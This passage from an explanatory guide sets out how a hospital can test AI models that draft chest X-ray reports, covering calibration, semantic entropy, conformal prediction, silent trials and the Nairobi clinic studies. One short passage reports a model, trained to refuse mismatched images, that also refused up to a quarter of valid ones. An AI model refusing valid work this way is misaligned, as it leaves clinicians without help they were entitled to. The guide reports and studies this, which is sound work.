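Unfamiliar cases and uncertain ones overlap only partly. A film from a new scanner may be unfamiliar but easy to read, while a faint shadow on an ordinary film may be hard to interpret even though the model has seen thousands like it. Unfamiliarity and uncertainty are both indirect signs of a wrong draft, which is what the hospital wants to catch.

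### Distance from the training data

A monitor can measure how far a new film lies from the training films in the model's internal representation. If h is the film's vector and μ is the average vector of the training films, the Mahalanobis distance is:

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The matrix Σ records how much each number in the vector varies across the training films and which numbers vary together. If the vector had only one number, the distance would be the number of standard deviations between the film and the training average. For example, if the training films averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 5, a film at 65 would have a distance of 3.

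*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detection methods on 14 datasets, mostly of tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. It measured how often each method ranked an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. On unfamiliar images that still resembled the familiar ones, Mahalanobis distance scored 78.6% on average. Flagging images for which the model's highest predicted probability was low scored 53.2%.

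One of their classifiers, trained to recognise instruments in gallbladder operations, shows why probabilities are so poor at detecting unfamiliar cases. Its average confidence was 79% when it identified a "grasper" in familiar images, but 94% when it gave the same answer for robotic instruments from operations on pigs, which it had never seen.

A version of the distance method that combines several layers of the model scored 96.1%, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading. The method detected a change of scanner very well but was much worse at detecting a change in cell type alone. A hospital's monitor could therefore flag every image from a new scanner yet miss a disease that was absent from the model's training data. Distance also depends on which features the model encodes. Surgical smoke was hard to detect in some images, probably because training a model to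 recognise instruments does little to make it encode smoke.

### Confidence and calibration

Many models attach a probability to an answer, and a hospital could return the cases with low ones. The number is useful only if the model is well calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To measure this, testers sort answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

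ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to 60 findings, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 70% confidence to another 40, of which 26 (65%) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open image-and-text models on questions about medical images. They measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer over 20 attempts. Every model was overconfident, and the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 20 to 34 points. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL averaged 95% confidence and 65% accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter version was less accurate but had almost the same gap, so using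 a larger model did not solve the problem. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help much either.

Platt scaling is a simple correction that uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit a curve that converts the model's confidence into a more realistic figure. When mid-sized models stated their confidence in words on open-ended questions, it cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 42 points to 4. A hospital would have to refit the curve if disease became rarer or more common among its patients.

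A well-calibrated model can still be bad at choosing which cases to return. A model that is right 65% of the time and gives every answer 65% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Platt scaling doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, so a hospital that returns the tenth of cases with the lowest confidence will return the same ones before and after scaling. On closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 55% of the time, before and after scaling.

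Byun and colleagues improved the order by adding a score for whether the answer seemed to depend on the image, which raised that 55% to 64%. *UniVRSE* (2025) describes a way to get such a score by comparing the model's answers about the original image with its answers about a distorted copy. This is similar to running a small image-removal test on every patient.

### Confidence stated in words

A hospital can also ask the model to state its confidence. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) calls this the most practical method because it needs no access to the model's internals, but adds that the stated confidence is poorly calibrated without further training.

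Part of the problem may be how a model turns what it has computed into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models' activations contain well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that the confidence the models state follows an almost unrelated direction in the activations. Someone with access to the activations could therefore estimate whether an answer is right better than someone relying on the model's stated confidence.

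Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train report-drafting models to give a calibrated confidence score for a whole report or for each statement. Scoring each statement would suit the hospital better, because the system could return one doubtful sentence to a clinician and keep the rest of the draft.

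### Agreement between repeated answers

If a model gives a different diagnosis each time it sees the same film, at least some of its answers are wrong. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement by meaning, so that "pneumonia" and "infection of the lung" count as one answer. If pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i, then:

entropy = −(p₁ log₁₀ p₁ + p₂ log₁₀ p₂ + …)

It is zero when all the answers agree. With 15 answers, it reaches its maximum of 1.18 when all of them differ.

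Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each of 706 questions about medical images 15 times. They discarded questions with an entropy above 0.3 and checked the accuracy of the rest. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but it answered fewer than half of the questions. The published percentages imply these counts:

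| GPT-4o at the 0.3 threshold | Answered | Returned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have been right | 255 | 110 | 365 |
| Would have been wrong | 79 | 262 | 341 |
| Total | 334 | 372 | 706 |

The filter returned 77% of the wrong answers, as it should, and 30% of the right ones, which it should not.

Many of the questions were easy, such as which organ the image showed. The 125 questions about abnormalities are much closer to what a drafting model does, and the filter did badly on them. GPT-4o answered only 11 and got four right. GPT-4.1 answered 31 and got three right, a lower accuracy (9.7%) than it had on all 125 (12.8%). The other 28 answers were wrong, but the model had given them fairly consistently.

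A threshold set for one kind of question may also fail on another. If the only possible answers are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", 15 answers split 10–5 have an entropy of 0.28, which passes because it is below the threshold of 0.3. Only an 8–7 split would exceed it. The hospital would have to set a separate threshold for yes-or-no findings.

Generating fifteen answers and comparing them cost about $0.72 per question at GPT-4o's prices and took about six seconds. A report with several findings would cost more.

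### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a list of possible answers and guarantees how often the list contains the right one. It needs a calibration set, a group of patients with confirmed diagnoses whose data the developer did not use for training.

Suppose the hospital has 499 such patients and accepts a 10% error rate:

1. For each patient, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
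2. It sorts the 499 scores from smallest to largest.
3. It takes as its threshold the score in position (499 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 450, rounding up if the result is not a whole number.
4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 450th smallest score is 0.70, the list includes every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a film 55% for pneumonia, 35% for heart failure and 10% for clear lungs, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* proposes sending a case to a pathologist when the list has several entries or none, and the X-ray service could apply the same rule.

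The proof of the guarantee is short. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 499, nothing marks out their score from the others, so it is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 450 places is 450 ÷ 500, or 90%, and in that case the true diagnosis is on the list. The model doesn't have to be good for this to work, because a poor model simply gets longer lists. (The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 499, the long-run figure would usually lie between about 87% and 93%.)

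The guarantee covers the lists as a whole, which makes it easy to misuse when deciding which cases to return to a clinician. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, point out that a yes-or-no model's lists can include the right answer 90% of the time in different ways. In 100 cases, it might give 80 correct single answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 lists containing both answers. Or it might give 90 lists containing both and 10 single answers, all wrong. If the hospital returned every list of two to a radiologist, 89% of the remaining answers would be right in the first example and none in the second. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend methods that directly control the accuracy of the answers a model keeps.

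### When the guarantee fails

The proof depends on the new patient resembling the calibration patients, and a hospital worries most about those who don't. Average coverage, like average accuracy, can also hide a badly served group. Suppose that a tenth of the calibration patients are very ill and had their X-rays in bed. Their lists contain the true diagnosis only 50% of the time, compared with 94.4% for everyone else:

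0.9 × 94.4% + 0.1 × 50% = 90%

The vendor can truthfully advertise 90%. At a hospital where such patients make up 40% of the total, the same lists would do much worse:

0.6 × 94.4% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

Nothing about either kind of patient has changed, only how many there are.

Tests on real data show both problems. On a public set of small chest X-ray images, *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports 90.0% coverage overall, but 84.2% in one class and 92.0% in the other. Mehrtens and colleagues found that lists were correct more often than average for harmless moles and less often than average for melanomas.

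Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, used photographs from an Indian eye hospital to calibrate lists of likely severity grades, drawn from a five-grade scale. On photographs from elsewhere, a standard method with a 90% target included the true grade only 63.2% of the time. Restricting the lists to neighbouring grades raised this to 67.6%. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that five kidney disease models, also with a 90% target, included the true answer for 80% to 98% of patients from their original dataset but for fewer than 25% of a small group from another, which is worse than picking one of the two possible answers at random.

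Recalibrating on local patients can restore the guarantee. The white blood cell study reset its threshold using 1,000 images from an outside collection, and coverage on another 1,000 was 90.2%. The hospital would need confirmed diagnoses for a similar number of its own films, and would have to repeat the work after the next change.

It could also calibrate each group of patients separately, but small groups make this difficult. With eight patients or fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the ranking, so every possible diagnosis has to go on the list. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) show that methods that protect particular groups often produce much longer lists. They also explain that no method can guarantee useful lists for each individual patient without further assumptions. Adding patients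 from more hospitals to a test doesn't solve this either. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a shortfall at one hospital can cancel out an excess at another.

An alarm for changes in the incoming data can help a hospital decide when to recheck the guarantee, but perhaps not how urgently. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard detectors flagged all eight, although the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Medical data may behave differently, but a hospital that gets an alarm should check some confirmed cases before deciding what it means.

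### Lists of whole reports

A radiology report can't be chosen from a short list of possible answers, so researchers generate several drafts and look for a set that probably contains an acceptable one. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) had a model write ten drafts for each of 97 chest X-ray studies. Radiologists judged only 39.4% of the 970 drafts acceptable.

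When the target was to include an acceptable draft 70% of the time, one method needed about five of the ten drafts and succeeded 67% to 68% of the time. Another exceeded the target but needed nearly all ten. A radiologist would write the report herself faster than she could read five to ten drafts.

Both methods used software to decide which calibration drafts were acceptable, by comparing the findings in each draft with those in the original report. The software's scores did not correlate positively with the radiologists' judgements. A guarantee calculated this way applies to the software's criterion for an acceptable report. Another automatic measure, which counts clinically significant errors, agreed with the radiologists much better (a correlation of 0.70), but not well enough to replace them. The study covers one model and one public dataset.

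### Letting the model decline

The drafting model could also abstain on its own. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that medical language models abstained more when they were more uncertain, and that offering an explicit option to abstain had more effect than altering the question. A hospital should therefore allow "cannot assess" as an output.

The wording of the request can also affect whether a model abstains. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers covered the main skin lesion in 200 images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. It abstained in 12% of cases and usually diagnosed a skin cancer in the rest. When they asked it to describe the image before deciding, it abstained in 72%.

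That is a large improvement, but more than a quarter of the covered lesions still receive a diagnosis. Training can also make a model too cautious. One model trained to refuse mismatched images also refused up to a quarter of valid ones. The hospital should therefore also test any such prompt on intact films and count how many the model refuses.

### How many drafts to return

Whatever score the hospital uses, a lower threshold catches more errors but returns more cases to clinicians. Suppose the X-ray service produces 1,000 drafts a week, 100 of which contain an important error. Suppose also that a clinician spends 75 seconds on a film without a draft and 45 seconds on one with a draft. All numbers are illustrative.

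| Drafts returned | Errors among them | Errors in the remaining drafts | Time the drafts save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 500 minutes |
| 100 | 35 | 65 of 900 (7.2%) | 450 minutes |
| 200 | 55 | 45 of 800 (5.6%) | 400 minutes |
| 400 | 80 | 20 of 600 (3.3%) | 300 minutes |

Returning the 100 most doubtful drafts takes 50 minutes and intercepts 35 errors, or less than a minute and a half per error. Returning 400 drafts instead of 200 takes another 100 minutes and intercepts 25 more errors, or four minutes per error. The hospital should compare these results with returning 400 drafts at random, which would intercept about 40 errors, because a score that does little better isn't worth paying for.

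The table probably makes the system look better than it is, because returned films are likely to be harder than average and take longer to read. Filtering may also make people rely too heavily on the remaining drafts, a possibility Wienholt and colleagues raise. Suppose a radiologist normally spots 60% of the errors in drafts and signs 40 wrong reports a week without a filter. If the system returns 200 drafts and she reads those films correctly, she should sign only 18. But if she trusts the remaining drafts more and spots just 20% of their errors, she will sign 36, only four fewer than without the filter.

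### Errors that look certain

Some errors escape all of these methods. Suppose the model reports pneumonia because of a portable scanner's marks. The training data include thousands of portable films, so this film is close to them. The marks are present at every reading, so 15 drafts agree. The model's confidence is high, and may even be well calibrated at the hospital that supplied the training data.

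Omissions are also hard to catch, because comparing repeated drafts reveals a missed tumour only if at least one draft mentions it. An X-ray filed under the wrong patient's name can go undetected if it looks ordinary.

The calibration cases can contain errors. Radiologists in the study by Kontogeorgis and colleagues judged 30 of the 97 original reports, written by other radiologists, to be clinically unacceptable. If the hospital treats such reports as correct, a model that repeats their mistakes will look accurate and well calibrated.

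Abstention may also fail to make a model use the image. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers rarely analyse this effect. Drafts based entirely on "cough and fever" could keep passing the filter, so the hospital should repeat its image-swap tests using only drafts the filter lets through.

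## Local testing, silent trials and clinical studies

The tests so far use cases with swapped films, misleading notes and other features chosen to expose particular faults. They can rule a model out, but they don't show how often its drafts are wrong for ordinary patients or whether patients benefit. To find out, the hospital can test the model on past cases, run it silently on live ones, let a few radiologists use it under supervision, and finally compare it with usual care. It should write down beforehand what result would end the process at each stage, because people who have spent months on a project tend to find reasons to continue.

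Zahran and colleagues limit the claims that each stage of testing can support. A test on an independent group of patients supports only the claim that the model works in that setting. Prospective use can support a claim about clinical performance or workflow. Only controlled evidence that the model improves treatment, outcomes, safety or use of resources supports a claim that it is clinically effective.

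### Past cases from the hospital's own files

For the first test, the hospital takes every chest X-ray from a recent period, including blurred or difficult ones. It gives the model each X-ray with the referral note and earlier records as they stood before anyone reported the X-ray. Unlike a vendor's results, this test can reveal model errors specific to that hospital, and it puts nobody at risk.

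The hospital also needs a reference standard, meaning an agreed right answer for each case. The signed report is convenient but unreliable, since radiologists often disagree with one another's reports. A better method is to have two radiologists read each film without seeing the draft or the signed report, and a third settle their disagreements. The hospital can then correct their answers using later results, such as CT scans. But doctors order CT scans mostly for patients they are worried about, so the reference standard will be least reliable for patients who seemed well.

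Staff should grade the old signed reports alongside the drafts, without knowing which is which. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study in which readers found 70.5% of AI-drafted chest X-ray reports acceptable, compared with 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. A hospital that saw only the first figure might reject the model.

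### How many cases the test needs

To estimate sensitivity to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs this many patients with the disease:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the sensitivity it expects. For 90% sensitivity and a margin of 5 percentage points:

n = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² = 138.3, or 139 patients

If 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to collect 139 ÷ 0.02, or 6,950, consecutive cases to find 139 patients with it. A service that produces 1,000 reports a week would take seven weeks. If two radiologists each spent 75 seconds on every film (an illustrative figure), they would need about 290 hours between them. Halving the margin of error would quadruple the number of patients needed. If the hospital wants equally precise results for each sex, it needs 139 women and 139 men with the disease.

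Staff can save work by searching the files for 139 patients with a confirmed diagnosis and adding a random sample of patients without the disease. They can then measure the model's sensitivity and specificity, and use these to calculate the positive predictive value at the true prevalence. But the search will miss patients whose disease nobody diagnosed. These patients probably had the faintest signs on the film, so leaving them out makes the model look better than it is.

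Rare errors need a different calculation. Suppose graders find no critical error in 300 drafts. If the true rate were e, the chance of this result would be (1 − e)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 1%. The result is therefore compatible with a critical error in one draft in 100, or ten a week at this hospital. To lower this limit to one in 1,000, graders would have to find no critical error in about 3,000 drafts.

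The stopping rule should use the worse end of each estimate's confidence interval. If the hospital requires 85% sensitivity for pneumonia and the model catches 125 of 139 cases (90%), the interval runs from about 85% to 95%, so the model barely passes. The hospital should also stop if the drafts contain more critical errors than its existing reports, or if the model clearly fails for one group of patients and the hospital can't avoid using it for that group.

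### Grading reports by how much harm an error could do

Counting errors without weighing them treats a misplaced comma like a missed tumour. Northwestern Medicine built its own model for drafting X-ray reports, and Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, graded the resulting reports on a four-point scale:

1. The grader disagrees with most of the report.
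2. The grader disagrees with critical findings but agrees with the others.
3. The grader agrees with critical findings but disagrees with others.
4. The report covers all findings appropriately.

A finding counted as critical if reporting it incorrectly would change the patient's immediate care. Graders scored the writing on a separate scale, so fluency did not raise a report's accuracy score.

Even on a good scale, an average score can hide critical errors. Suppose one model gets 90 fours and 10 twos on 100 reports, and another gets 80 fours and 20 threes. Both average 3.8, but the first made critical errors in 10 reports and the second made none. The hospital should therefore report the share of drafts with a critical error.

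The graders should not work for the vendor or know who wrote which report. They will still disagree. All of the graders at Northwestern gave the same accuracy score to only 61.4% of reports. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had physicians grade clinical notes from Nairobi, Kenya, and measured how well they agreed on whether a note showed an error:

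kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The graders' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If two graders each found errors in 30% of reports, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.3² + 0.7²), and a kappa of 0.25 would raise that to only about 69%. If the disagreement is random, it favours neither the model nor the radiologists, but it can hide a real difference between them. The hospital should have at least a quarter of the reports graded twice, as Korom and colleagues did, to measure how noisy the grades are.

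#### A language model as the grader

Physicians are expensive, so hospitals will be tempted to have a language model grade the reports. Korom and colleagues tried this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. When grading the patient's history on a five-point scale, GPT-4.1 came within one point of a physician 87.0% of the time, while two physicians came within one point of each other 77.8% of the time. The measure may explain part of GPT-4.1's higher agreement, because a grader who stays near the middle of the scale is seldom more than a point away from another grader. GPT-4.1's kappa with physicians on whether the history contained any error was 0.283, barely higher than the 0.260 between physicians.

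The study's AI tool also appeared to reduce treatment errors more when the models rated its effect (21.5% with GPT-4.1 and 19.1% with o3) than when physicians did (12.7%). The tool ran on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and Korom and colleagues acknowledge that its influence on the notes could explain the larger effects. Clinicians who follow one language model's advice may write notes that another language model rates more highly.

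*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on X-ray reports, which the models checked without being given worked examples. A hospital could still use a language model from a different company to pick out suspicious drafts for physicians to read first, but it should not use that model to estimate the error rate.

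### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients' data, but the staff treating them cannot see its output. The model has only the data that has arrived by the time it runs, whereas tests on past cases use complete records. The trial therefore tests the hospital's data connections as well as the model.

A model can perform much worse in a silent trial than it did in development. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an obstruction is causing an infant's swollen kidney. Its score for ranking obstructed kidneys above others fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, which is no better than chance, in the silent trial. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the image format had changed. After they corrected these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further groups of patients.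 Testing on new patients was important because a model will usually do well on the group whose data developers used to repair it.

At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues tested a system that searched the model's draft reports for an unexpected collapsed lung that needed urgent attention. It ran silently on 97,651 X-rays over 11 weeks and flagged 78, of which 56 showed a collapsed lung according to the final report. Six of the flagged cases that led radiologists to phone the clinical team should not have met the system's criteria. The system had flagged them without the patient's location and the reports on earlier scans, which reached the electronic record late. A retrospective test using the completed records would not have revealed these errors.

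The trial also shows how slowly evidence about rare findings accumulates. Only 33 of those X-rays met all the criteria, and the system flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 56% to 85%.

For each patient, the hospital should log:

- the version of the model and its settings
- every input that reached the model, with its time of arrival
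- the draft, when it appeared, and any failure to produce one
- the report that the radiologist signed without seeing the draft
- later scans, diagnoses and corrections to the report

Silent trials have no standard length. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, cites another review that found inconsistent terms and reporting and no formal guidance for silent trials. Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, silently ran a model for predicting length of stay for six months and 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. The researchers reported accuracy by month, so they could have seen a decline that a single average would hide. For the X-ray model, seven weeks would supply enough cases of a condition with 2% prevalence, but pneumonia is seasonal, so a summer trial would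 give little evidence of how the model performs in January. If the vendor changes the model during the trial, the count should start again.

Permission for a silent trial is usually easier to get than for a trial that affects care. Managers in England's National Health Service were able to approve a silent run of a chest X-ray tool as a service evaluation, and the results informed its settings and safety documents (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*). American hospitals may face more paperwork. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for an ethics board to check whether the software is a medical device and how it performs in different groups of patients. The guide also recommends stress tests, for example on images degraded by metal implants, before anyone uses the output.

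Keeping the outputs hidden raises an ethical problem, because the tool may detect a danger that clinicians miss. During Northwestern's silent run, the emergency department sent home a patient with a large collapsed lung that the first reading had missed, and called the patient back six hours later. In the Nairobi study, where the tool ran silently for the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had raised several alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Nobody can know whether visible alerts would have saved the patient. A hospital could have a radiologist outside the care team check the hidden drafts each day for a few life-threatening findings and phone the ward after confirming one. The evaluation would then have to record those calls, because they change the patients' care.

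The hospital should halt the trial if accuracy is clearly lower than on past cases, if inputs are often missing, or if drafts appear after the radiologist has begun reporting. A fault in the data connection may be easy to repair, but the system needs a new silent run afterwards.

### Supervised use by a few clinicians

A silent trial can't show how people respond to a model. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early studies in live care, therefore recommends that researchers report the system's accuracy and also describe how clinicians used it and what went wrong.

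The Nairobi study tested AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. An earlier version appeared only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in about 60% of visits. Penda had audited 100 of those cases and found no unsafe advice.

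Penda treated the new version's first month, February 2025, as a trial period and sent staff to watch clinicians at work. The observers found that the tool had slowed badly as more people used it at once, so its advice often came too late. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

A bigger problem was that the alerts at first made little difference, although Penda's reviewers thought they were generally good. Clinicians who could see them ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same as those who couldn't. After managers coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, the rate fell to 20% among those who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't. In the first month, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after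 the tool had repeatedly recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The clinician may not have seen the alerts, because the software did not yet display them reliably.

The hospital could start by giving the X-ray model to three or four radiologists on day shifts. It should record what they change in the drafts and how many they sign unchanged. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays and increasingly accepted drafts without revision. The researchers took this as a sign of growing confidence, but it doesn't show whether the confidence was deserved. To check, the hospital can have another radiologist read a sample of the X-rays whose drafts were signed unchanged, without seeing the reports. It should stop the trial if this review shows more critical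 errors than there were before the drafts were introduced, or if checking the drafts takes as much time as they save.

### Studies of drafted X-ray reports

Huang and colleagues conducted the largest of these studies in live care. They compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using the model's drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they had the model. The average time per X-ray fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. This 29-second saving is close to the half-minute that Northwestern's chief of emergency radiology estimated he saved. Times did not change among radiologists without the model, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the difference.

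Colleagues then graded 400 reports from each period without knowing which were which, and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections or other notes to 16 of the earlier reports and 17 of the later ones. These results are reassuring, but they don't prove that the reports were equally safe. If 5% of reports normally contained a critical error, for example, a comparison of this size could easily miss a rise to 7%. The researchers also point out that they didn't assign the drafts at random.

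*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-drafted reports at three Chinese hospitals. Two junior radiologists reported on each of 296 patients, one with a draft and one without. The drafts cut the average time from 147.6 to 120.6 seconds and raised the quality score from 4.12 to 4.36. Because both radiologists read the same films, differences between patients can't explain the result. But a senior radiologist reviewed both versions before issuing a final report, so the study can't show what would happen if a junior radiologist signed the report alone.

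Smaller experiments also recorded time savings, but the size varied. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists worked with simulated drafts, half of which contained planted errors, and their average time fell from 573 to 435 seconds. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, another three radiologists saved 7.8% of their time on 50 films, which could be due to chance. Those who accepted the most suggestions saved up to 27%, but time alone doesn't show whether they had good reason to accept them or checked less.

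None of these studies was designed to measure whether patients recovered sooner or died less often. Based on the Northwestern and Chinese results, a hospital can reasonably expect faster reports if its radiologists work in a similar way to those in the studies.

### Two studies of patients in Nairobi

The best evidence on patients comes from AI Consult, which reads text but not images. Korom and colleagues studied its introduction at 15 clinics, where Penda randomly gave it to half of the clinicians. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in the same network (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*), again comparing clinicians with and without the tool. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

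| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | January to April | April to July |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| Quality of care on paper | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan about 1.7 times as high |
| Patients' outcomes, with and without the tool | Not feeling better: 3.8% and 4.3% | Treatment failure: 2.2% and 2.0% |
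| Length of visit, with and without the tool | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 minutes in both groups |

Neither difference in patients' outcomes was statistically significant. In the trial, treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, but the groups were spread differently across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). Agweyu and colleagues put this at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

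The tool may have improved the notes more than the care, which would explain the gap between errors and outcomes. The graders saw only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. If a clinician asked about a cough but did not write it down, a grader could count an error in history-taking that never happened. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at two Nigerian clinics that avoids much of this problem. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Clinic physicians, who examined and treated the same patients, assessed both plans without knowing which was which, and patients had laboratory tests for common conditions.

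The other explanation is that care did improve but the trial was too small to detect the benefit. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Suppose the tool really reduces failures from 2.0% to 1.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting this, each group needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ 0.005² = 10,780 patients

The trial had fewer than half that number in each group, and randomising clinicians instead of patients raises the number needed further. For rarer outcomes, such as death, Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 100,000 patients would be needed.

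Asking patients how they feel is not an easy substitute. Korom and colleagues got answers from fewer than 40% of patients. In their study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were also less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). A tool that reduces unnecessary antibiotic prescribing could therefore improve patients' treatment but leave them less satisfied. OpenAI funded the study, which tested a tool that used its model, and took part in the analysis.

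Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases. The trial found no serious harm from the tool, but low compliance limits the harm bad advice can do, so a hospital whose staff follow advice more readily can't assume the tool will be as safe there.

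Evidence for narrower tools can come closer to proof because these tools do one job with a quick, measurable result. Zahran and colleagues describe a trial at four stroke centres of software that spots a blocked artery on a scan and alerts the team. The centres started using it at different times, in random order. Among 243 patients, doctors began removing the clot 11 minutes sooner with the software. The faster start doesn't establish that patients recovered better. Another study found that software for detecting bleeding in the brain did not speed up radiologists' reports.

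A single hospital can't run a trial of 20,000 patients, but it can use the same staggered design. It can give the drafts to a few radiologists at a time, in random order, and compare reporting times, corrections and blindly graded accuracy between those who have the drafts and those still waiting. Before starting, it should set a limit on how much worse the graded accuracy can be with the drafts, and it should withdraw them if the difference exceeds that limit. For evidence on deaths or missed cancers, it will depend on larger studies that the vendor or a group of hospitals pays for.

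### Reading other people's studies

Reporting guidelines help a hospital to see what a published study leaves out. Zahran and colleagues used seven of them to appraise research:

| Guideline | What it covers | What a hospital can look for |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Building or testing a prediction model | Who the patients were, and how the researchers defined the outcome and handled missing data |
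| PROBAST+AI | Judging the risk of bias in such a study | Whether the results are trustworthy and apply to the hospital's patients |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy | The reference standard, and which patients the researchers excluded |
| CLAIM | AI for medical images | Where the images came from, and how the researchers prepared and labelled them |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use in live care | How clinicians used the system, and its errors and safety problems |
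| SPIRIT-AI | The plan for a trial | The outcomes and the version of the model, fixed before the trial starts |
| CONSORT-AI | The results of a trial | How staff handled inputs and outputs, and an analysis of errors |

A study can follow its reporting guideline fully and still be weak. The before-and-after comparison at Northwestern followed CLAIM, for instance, but clear reporting can't make up for its lack of random assignment. The guidelines do make it harder to hide a weakness, such as a reference standard based entirely on the old signed reports.

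### Repeating the tests at a small hospital

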